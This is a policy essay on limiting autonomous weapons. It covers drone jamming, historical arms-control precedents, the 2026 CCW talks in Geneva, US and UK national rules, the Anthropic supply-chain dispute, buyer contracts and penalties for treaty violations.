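Waiting for a human decision is usually much less dangerous. If a drone loses its radio link and never receives an order, its operator loses a cheap drone and the target gets away. Suppose each drone costs $500 and jamming stops 60% of them. The army must launch 250 drones to carry out 100 attacks, so jamming costs it an extra $75,000, which a state at war can afford. If jamming stops 95%, the army needs 2,000 drones and an extra $950,000, and its commanders will be much more tempted to let the drones attack by themselves.

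The submarine rules also show how an enemy can make a rule harder to follow without breaking it. British guns and radios made it more dangerous for German submarines to give warnings. Jammers likewise make it riskier for drones to wait for orders, and no army will stop jamming to help its enemy keep a treaty. But a fibre-optic cable can sometimes keep a drone's operator in control, while submarines had no comparable way to give a warning and stay hidden.

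### What the survey of past limits found

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They wrote histories of the main cases and listed 44 attempts in a table, with a verdict on most. Their explanation builds on the work of legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who listed features that make weapons easier or harder to regulate.

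Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors into two groups. The *desirability* of a limit depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war. *Feasibility* depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply with it and see that others are complying, and how many states have to take part.

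They found that bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Their table lists 16 bans on using a weapon. They judged the outcomes of 13 and found that nine held fully or mostly. They class only three attempts as regulating use. The rules for submarines and landmines failed, and those for incendiary weapons had mixed results.

Comparing poison gas with bombing suggests why some limits hold better than others. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, even after they had begun bombing each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who can't negotiate need a simple rule that both will recognise. "No gas" was simple enough, whereas allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. Leaders could also keep gas in depots under central control,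 but bomber crews had to find the right target at night. On 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint on bombing cities collapsed.

Central control matters for autonomous weapons too. If a junior officer can switch a drone to autonomous mode, a government may break a treaty without deciding to. The government could reduce that risk by keeping the autonomy software off its drones, or by requiring a digital key that only headquarters holds to turn on autonomous mode.

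The survey also found that whether a limit held depended heavily on fear of retaliation and little on the agreement's legal status. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but not against countries that could retaliate with gas. Agreements could also work without formal inspection if states had some other way to observe what their rivals were doing.

These findings can show what might go wrong, but they can't give the odds that a new treaty will succeed. Forty-four attempts are too few to separate so many factors, and they aren't independent, since limits on chemical weapons, for example, appear several times. States also rarely negotiate over weapons they are determined to keep, so the attempts least likely to succeed may be missing from the table. All three cases of informal restraint in the table count as successes, but failed ones may be missing too, because they leave no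 treaty for historians to find.

The verdicts also depend on judgement. Scharre and Lamberth assessed the factors knowing how each case had ended, which makes it easier to find one that fits. They class the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban in their table, but discuss it as a rule that allowed some bombing and banned the rest. They rate the BWC as "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is reasonable if success means that most countries complied, but for an American government deciding whether to trust the treaty, the Soviet violation was the most important case.

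### Soldiers, vehicles and incoming missiles

Autonomous weapons don't all have the same prospects. The table applies the survey's factors, along with the availability of substitutes, to three types.

| | Anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Anti-vehicle drones | Missile defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of attacking without a human decision** | Moderate, and higher under jamming | Low with a working link, high under jamming | Very high when several missiles arrive at once |
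| **Revulsion** | Strong | Weak | Very weak |
| **Substitutes** | Remotely operated drones, artillery, rifles | Remotely operated drones, including ones on fibre-optic cables | Few |
| **Clarity of a limit** | Fairly clear, except for weapons that home in on rifles or radios | Poor, because the same drone may or may not wait for an order | Good for an exemption based on a fixed mount |
| **Cost of complying in war** | Some missed attacks | Many missed attacks if the enemy jams well | Possibly the ship and its crew |
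| **Evidence of a breach** | Captured software, repeated attacks on people far from military objects | Sometimes a wreck or an impossible number of attacks | Mostly the defender's own records |

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would have the most in common with the ban on blinding lasers. In both cases, the public dislikes the weapon, armies have other ways to attack soldiers, and the rule is easy to state. Soldiers on both sides would also be the victims, so each army has a reason to want the other to hold back. But armies had not fielded blinding lasers when states banned them, whereas autonomous drones may already have killed soldiers in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons are also harder to replace. A remotely operated drone can substitute for an autonomous one only until the enemy jams it, which is when an army most wants autonomy.

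Lasers and anti-personnel drones also differ in who can make them. Many states, armed groups and even hobbyists can build a small drone that recognises people. Scharre and Lamberth suggested that states worried about swarms of such drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not, because inspectors can see a drone's size but not what its software can do. Persuading states to accept such a ban would have been hard in 2022, and the drone war in Ukraine has made it much harder.

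A rule requiring a human decision for anti-vehicle drones would resemble the submarine rules. Following it would be little disadvantage in peacetime and at the start of a war, but the disadvantage could grow as jamming improved. A truck is an ordinary military target, so there would be little public outrage to hold a government back. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) argues that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control is doing badly, but that states should still regulate it because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the benefits. The risks may outweigh the benefits for everyone taken together, but that won't restrain a commander who is losing most drones to jamming. Limits on area, duration and types of target might last longer, because a drone can follow them without a radio link.

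A rule requiring a person to approve each shot is poorly suited to missile defences, because a crew that waits too long to fire may die, as a submarine's crew might after surfacing. Exempting guns like the Phalanx would weaken the rule only slightly, since they fire at missiles and aircraft.

Even a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons could collapse by accident, as the restraint on bombing did in 1940. If a drone built to hunt trucks mistakes a group of soldiers for one, the other side sees an autonomous attack on people and can retaliate within hours by loading new software onto drones it already has. Fear of such quick retaliation would discourage deliberate cheating, but the speed would also leave very little time to examine the wreck and find out whether the first attack was a mistake.

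## Negotiating with states that can refuse: the Geneva talks and treaties without the major powers

Even a ban limited to weapons that target people would need governments to agree. Their main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, where any one of the 128 parties can block a decision.

### One objection is enough

CCW parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In reality, the same few states make most of the objections on autonomous weapons.

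A state can block the procedure of talks as well as their substance. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and couldn't formally review how the convention was working, according to a Japanese news report on the final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

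A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties by May 2026. Russia and the United States could therefore have let other states write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then stayed out. But other governments, journalists and courts might still have judged them by it. This would help explain why both governments fought over the wording, though neither gave it as its reason.

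### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

Governments came to Geneva with different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, and argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes as they wrote it. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed allowing two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to work on it.

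| Plan | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

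A clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028 early in the week. Løvold describes how the wording then changed:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the text in square brackets, which mark words that someone disputes. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", which would mostly codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate". Few people seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
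3. During the night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version dropped the presumption.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

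Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. But the final document matches the last step, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian also blamed the collapse on Russian objections. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, but that explanation is harder to check.

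The adopted mandate requires the expert group to write, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

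Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Earlier mandates partly support his view. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled, and now the group has to write the instrument.

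The verb probably mattered less than the all-night argument over it suggests, because Russia could also have vetoed the result of a negotiation. Losing the word "protocol" was worse for the treaty's supporters. The word would have settled that the talks were meant to produce binding law, and supporters now have to win that argument in 2028 against states that have just rejected it.

### What the counts of supporters measure

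Campaigners and diplomats cite several numbers to show how many states want a treaty. They measure different things.

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 44 | Negotiating on the basis of the expert group's draft, in a paper of November 2025 |
| More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | The same, by August 2026 |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one, in November 2026 |
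| 163 | A UN resolution that calls on CCW parties to move to negotiations, in October 2026 |

Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) list the 44 states by name in the paper they submitted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the count of more than 70, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) adds that 66 of them belong to the CCW. Those 66 are just over half of its parties. These states accepted a text as a starting point, and some may have wanted a non-binding result.

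The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* overstates what the count shows. Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and a government can be open to negotiations but still dislike the resulting treaty.

Support was broadest in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, so 92% of the states that took part supported it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the resolution calls for negotiations on an "instrument", which could be a non-binding document.

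The General Assembly decides by majority, so five opponents couldn't stop the resolution. But the Assembly can't force the CCW to act, and three weeks later the United States and Russia each had a veto in Geneva. None of the four counts measures how many states would let foreign inspectors examine their drones.

### Reasons for and against new law

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes, that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could start following it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

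American governments have resisted a treaty for years, but their arguments have shifted. An American official proposed a code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). A State Department spokesman later told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate, partly because states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. The expert group settled much of that disagreement in September 2026 with its characterization of autonomous weapons. The American delegate praised it as an agreement that had "long eluded us", according to the United Nations transcript. Two months later the United States still opposed a treaty, so the lack of a definition was evidently not the main obstacle.

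The argument about flexibility is better, because a treaty that takes years to ratify could easily describe drones that nobody builds any more. But negotiators can put technical details in an annex that members update separately. In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to its lists without renegotiating the treaty.

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It said it saw no convincing argument for additional "preventive" restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. It also called the CCW the best place for the talks and said that discussing the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, which helps explain this preference.

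China said at the same meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention, and that the next mandate should be decided by consensus. This committed China to very little and is consistent with its later abstention. Israel called the CCW the most appropriate forum and stressed that the September report does not prejudge the nature of any agreement. It gave no reason in its statement for opposing binding law, although it voted against the resolution in October. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with broad support that would preserve the September consensus. It did not request a binding treaty or rule one out.

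The states that want a treaty think existing law leaves too much unsettled. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine that law, and New Zealand wanted common obligations and standards. The Red Cross argued in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will often not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. Norway and Switzerland would accept a mix of binding rules and guidelines, which could in principle have been a compromise with Washington.

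If existing law is enough because IHL already requires everything a careful army does, a treaty that repeated those duties in more detail would barely add to that army's obligations. In a 2024 submission, the United States said that states should spell out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and mentioned draft articles it had proposed with other countries. It therefore accepts detailed rules but objects to making them binding. It could argue that a binding text would be a compromise with 127 other governments and might go further than current law, or that its rivals would sign the treaty and ignore it. The second argument is about verification, and the United States doesn't seem to have made it.

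### Verification hardly came up

The word "verification" appears once in the transcript of the September session on autonomous weapons, where the interpreter's English version has the French delegate listing "verification measures" among the contents of the expert group's report. This may be a mistake in the interpretation or the automatic transcript, because the report gives no outsider a right to inspect anything. No government at that session opposed a treaty on the grounds that inspectors couldn't check compliance or would learn too much.

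The American delegate suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and called this a transparency measure. A week earlier, Türkiye had made a point closer to the question of inspections, saying that nothing in the report required states to share source code. The new mandate covers measures to implement the law, which could include verification, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't list verification among the topics. Delegates may have discussed it behind closed doors in November.

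If an inspector could confirm that every drone waits for a human order, and would learn nothing else, the American arguments about flexibility and the lack of need for new law would be just as strong. So would Russia's claim that existing law is enough. These are objections to the law itself rather than to inspection. When the United States refused the biological weapons protocol in 2001, Ambassador Mahley said that inspections would find little and expose secrets, objections that a perfect inspector would have answered.

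This doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection is usually the main obstacle to arms control. Governments that reject any new limit have no reason to discuss how to check it, and CCW protocols don't provide for inspections, so few delegates would have expected them here. Some governments may also want to protect their secrets, even if the reason they give is flexibility. But if the stated reasons are the real ones, solving the verification problem would not have changed the result in Geneva. A solution would matter more if Russia or the United States one day wanted a limit and had to decide whether to trust the other.

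### How landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments have done this twice after failing to get what they wanted there. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, but did not ban the mines. Canada invited willing states to write their own ban, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode on landing and can explode later if a civilian picks one up. Norway started separate talks, and 94 states signed the resulting ban in Oslo in December 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

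The countries that joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and, by the end of 2023, all the cluster munitions they had declared.

The treaties' effect on non-members is harder to judge. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States used hardly any after the Gulf War of 1991. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. The treaties and the stigma they created probably contributed, but the United States also had precise bombs that could serve many of the same purposes. Restraint weakened once a large war began. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a delivery of anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty.

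Stigma also depends on whether outsiders can recognize the weapon. The cluster munitions treaty defines what it bans partly by physical features. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one weighs more than four kilograms and can detect a single target. Outsiders can check some of these conditions by examining and weighing the remains. But a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a person directed to its target.

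States can dispute an alleged violation even when the evidence is a physical object such as a mine. In 2025 mines injured Thai soldiers near the Cambodian border, and Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the mine ban treaty, of laying new ones. Cambodia replied that they were left over from earlier wars. Investigators could at least examine the mines for age and wear, but software shows no physical signs of age, and its owner can change the date on a file.

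### Russia's neighbours withdraw

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. These governments said the Russian threat had grown and their armies needed more ways to defend their territory. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty.

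Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.

The five countries made up only about 3% of the landmine treaty's members, but they were among those with the most obvious military use for mines. The treaty required them to give up a weapon that Russia kept. They accepted this while an invasion seemed unlikely, but not after Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would again require them to give up weapons that Russia could keep, with the war still fresh in their memory.

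Leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be easier than leaving the landmine treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining that treaty in 2012, so it has to make or buy new ones before it can lay a minefield. A country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might only have to load software onto drones it already owned, and it could write that software during the notice period. This might make nervous governments more willing to join, since they would permanently give up less, but their membership would also reassure rivals less.

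### A treaty without the leading powers

Some governments that want rules warn against writing them outside the Geneva talks. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant autonomous capabilities stayed out. South Korea feared that separate efforts would be less coherent. Like Austria, South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but it cautioned that moving the talks could deepen divisions.

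Their warning is strongest for a treaty meant to restrain the leading powers. No agreement among other countries would have kept the Russian drones away from Zaporizhzhia. But staying in the CCW doesn't restrain Russia either, and it gives Russia no reason to hurry. A credible plan to leave might give it one, because if Washington and Moscow expected a treaty anyway, they might prefer one they had helped write.

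The General Assembly can adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within a week, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 would be more than enough to repeat this, although some of those states would surely drop out once they saw a binding text. Adopting a treaty doesn't make its opponents join. The Assembly's members wrote a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

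Negotiators have tried to protect treaty members from rivals that do not join. Many states that accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. A similar clause could let members use autonomous weapons against an enemy that had already done so. It might keep Estonia in a treaty, but Russian drones appear to have attacked autonomously already, so Estonia could claim from the first day of a war that the limit no longer applied. Negotiators can also keep a treaty from taking effect until the important states have ratified it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires 44 listed states to ratify it and has still not taken effect.

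A treaty without the leading powers would probably work best if it banned only autonomous weapons that target people, because requiring a human to approve every attack on a vehicle would be much more likely to drive out countries near Russia.

Members could also use such a treaty to test methods of inspection. Countries such as Brazil and Austria have little reason to fear each other, so each could let the other examine the checkpoint that controls a drone's weapon. They could also build the recording devices that Gubrud and Altmann proposed and try to cheat them. Success between friendly countries wouldn't prove that the devices could withstand cheating by a hostile army, but it would give Russia and the United States a working design to test for weaknesses, rather than only a proposal.

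## Making limits hold: national rules, suppliers and penalties for violation

The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, but since 2012 its armed forces have had their own written rule, Directive 3000.09, on how the Pentagon may develop, test and use such weapons. The Pentagon can apply the directive without foreign inspectors or an agreement with Russia, but it can also waive or rewrite the directive as long as it tells Congress.

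### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans no weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide broadly how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control each attack manually. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation.

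The approval procedure is more demanding than that wording. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. A second review takes place before troops receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator.

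The truck-hunting drone would need both approvals if it had an out-of-the-loop mode, even if it also had a mode that waited for orders. Its countdown mode would need them too, because the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The expert group in Geneva left unclear whether such a weapon counts. A drone that could only attack targets chosen by an operator would be exempt, and so would supervised defences that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons, or to agencies outside the department, such as the CIA.

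Some of the directive's requirements resemble the language that governments dropped from the expert group's text in September. The Pentagon's AI principles include "traceable" and "reliable", and the directive calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. American engineers and officers owe these duties to their own superiors, and foreign governments have no right to see the results.

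The reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it makes a foreign inspector's work harder, because the same ability would let an army quickly remove the code that makes the weapon wait for an order. A substantial change to the algorithms requires a new senior review, though only people inside the government would know whether that review took place.

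In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgency, so the rule would probably be weakest in a war. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about every waiver and, within 30 days, about any change to the directive. The Pentagon must also report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress can therefore object, but rivals may learn very little and can't tell how strict the reviews are. Lawfare cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through a review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the procedure without adding any major limit.

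### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions instead of a rewrite. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the requirements have changed.

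Democrats in Congress feared that the update would loosen safety procedures and reduce human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further in March, saying that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. That claim looks wrong if it refers to the directive, since the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement three weeks later. The memo may still have made officers less inclined to delay a weapon because of that requirement.

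A Senate committee tried to protect the reviews by writing them into law. Its draft defence bill would also make the Pentagon keep records of how weapons select targets and collect data on failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defence secretary could not abolish such duties alone. The records would resemble those that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, except that nobody would seal them for an outside auditor. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text in June, but the rest of Congress could still change or drop it. The Pentagon had meanwhile proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

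The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to help the forces "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed weapons (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its commander will have a strong interest in quick approvals.

Even an unchanged directive could miss much of what software now does. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and a co-author at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the program that directs many drones at once may soon make the decisions. Suppose a program at headquarters picks 50 trucks and sends 50 simple drones to their coordinates. The program has selected the targets, not a person or any of the drones. The paper proposes that the directive cover such a program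 as a weapon in its own right.

### Britain's stronger words and looser procedure

British policy sounds stricter than American policy. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional debate, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's commitment to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". British governments have said that they have no fully autonomous weapons and don't intend to develop any. American officials have made no such promise, and say that rivals may compel them to build such weapons.

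But Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes its promise hard to test, and its term "context-appropriate" is about as vague as the American "appropriate". The American directive sets out who has to approve a weapon and which weapons are exempt from review, so an American official who skipped a step would at least be breaking a specific rule. Other governments have to rely on both countries' own accounts of what happens in practice.

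### A promise about nuclear weapons

China and the United States have made each other one promise on human control. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. They didn't sign a treaty, define "control" or provide for any inspection.

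The promise covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. Software could classify radar signals as incoming missiles and recommend a launch. A president with ten minutes to respond might then give the order mainly because the software recommended it, an example of automation bias.

Neither country could check the other's compliance with the Lima statement, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. But neither has much reason to cheat, since presidents want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war and would gain little by secretly handing that power to a machine. The most likely exception is a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case. It could pass on launch orders after an attack, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker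 still had to decide. If the Lima statement works, it is because each side mostly wants to do what it promised. Commanders who are losing drones to jamming have more reason to break a promise to keep humans in control.

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, but the American rules behind it have changed. Guidance issued under Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024 forbade using AI to remove the human from decisions on nuclear weapons, and Trump's June memorandum rescinded both. Trump's memorandum replaced Biden's wholesale, so the change is weak evidence of any wish to automate a launch. A law from December 2024 still makes it American policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action, and the Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for a decision to launch.

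### When a supplier sets the limit

Private companies make much of the AI that armies use, so a company could try to impose a limit that its government would refuse to accept from a rival power. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the company meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Such a designation lets officials keep a company's products out of sensitive contracts, and lawmakers intended it mainly for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage.

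Courts have split over the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

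If that reasoning survives, the more effective a supplier's limit is, the more of a liability it becomes. A model that refuses to pick targets shows the company's influence over it, while a written promise the company can't enforce poses no threat. Winning the case wouldn't give Anthropic its assurances either. The California ruling protects a company from punishment for what it says, but the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

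The June memorandum turns the government's position into general policy. It tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is the natural reading after the quarrel with Anthropic, though the memorandum is less explicit.

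The same sentence in the memorandum would obstruct some methods of verifying a treaty. If each drone's chip accepted only software that both rivals had signed, Russia could block an American update. Under the memorandum, agencies are supposed to deny adversaries that kind of power over military systems, so an American government that wanted such a treaty would first have to change its own policy.

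A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that an army that depends on one supplier's consent could lose a weapon in the middle of a battle. For this reason, CSIS recommends that the military own the software that directs its drones. The argument is strong against a company that could switch off a system already in use, but much weaker against one that states its terms before anybody signs a contract.

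Competition weakens suppliers' ability to enforce limits. If five companies could do the job and each had an independent 60% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 8% of the time. The memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors, and an army can also download a model and run it without anyone's permission. Small drones like those at Zaporizhzhia may not need a leading company's help. Anthropic's refusal wouldn't have stopped that attack, though it could matter for software that plans a campaign.

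### What buyers can demand

Countries that import their drones can set conditions before they pay. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarizes a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah for African governments. A study they cite counted 167 types or batches of drones with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. The buyers often couldn't check sellers' claims about the software.

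Gor and Yeboah want contracts to require the seller to declare every autonomous function and targeting limit, hand over test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Assessors would test the drones on delivery and after each update. If the seller's claims proved false, the buyer could suspend or end the contract. This arrangement handles updates better than a single inspection, because a seller that wants further payments has a reason to submit each new version.

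Testing is expensive for a small buyer, so the proposal includes shared regional assessors. If a country bought 200 drones at $50,000 each and proper tests cost $3 million, the tests would add 30% to the price. If ten countries placed the same order and shared one set of tests, the tests would add 3%.

The main weakness is that the contract binds the seller but not the army that buys the drones. Unless the seller had locked the software, a government could insist on a drone that waits for an order and later hire a programmer to remove that requirement. The scheme also doesn't cover Russia, Ukraine or the United States, which build most of their own drones. It may do more for the exporters' other customers, because a manufacturer that has to produce test evidence for Africa can hardly tell a European buyer that none exists. Directive 3000.09 itself would put no pressure on American exporters,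 because it leaves foreign sales to the ordinary approval process. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized that version of the directive as an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

### Penalties between states

A treaty member that catches another cheating can stop complying too, impose sanctions, cut off exports or try to prosecute the people responsible. Each of these responses has particular problems when the violation involves autonomous weapons.

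A state can withdraw quickly after a violation, since its army can load autonomous software as fast as its rival did, but the law limits withdrawal. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach, except for humanitarian provisions that protect people. If Russia broke a cap on the number of autonomous drones, its rivals could drop the cap, but they might have to keep obeying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people even after Russia broke it. A government near Russia would be wary of joining on those terms. Negotiators could avoid disputes over which rules still apply by stating in the treaty which ones lapse after a breach.

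Export controls can work only if the violator needs foreign parts. Western governments restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, yet an Nvidia module that Ukrainians found in a Russian missile dated from March 2025. Smugglers could fit 10,000 of these modules in a van. Controls probably make the modules more expensive and slower to obtain, which might hurt a maker of very cheap drones, but they have not kept them out of Russian weapons.

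Prosecutors need a person to charge and, for most war crimes, proof of what that person intended. After an attack like the one on Zaporizhzhia, they could investigate whoever entered the gas station as a destination, but the software selected the exact target. Breaking an arms control treaty is also not an international crime by itself, though governments can make it one. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court added the use of blinding lasers to its list of war crimes, for states that accept the amendment. They could do the same for autonomous weapons that target people, but Russia and the United States don't belong to the court.

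### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

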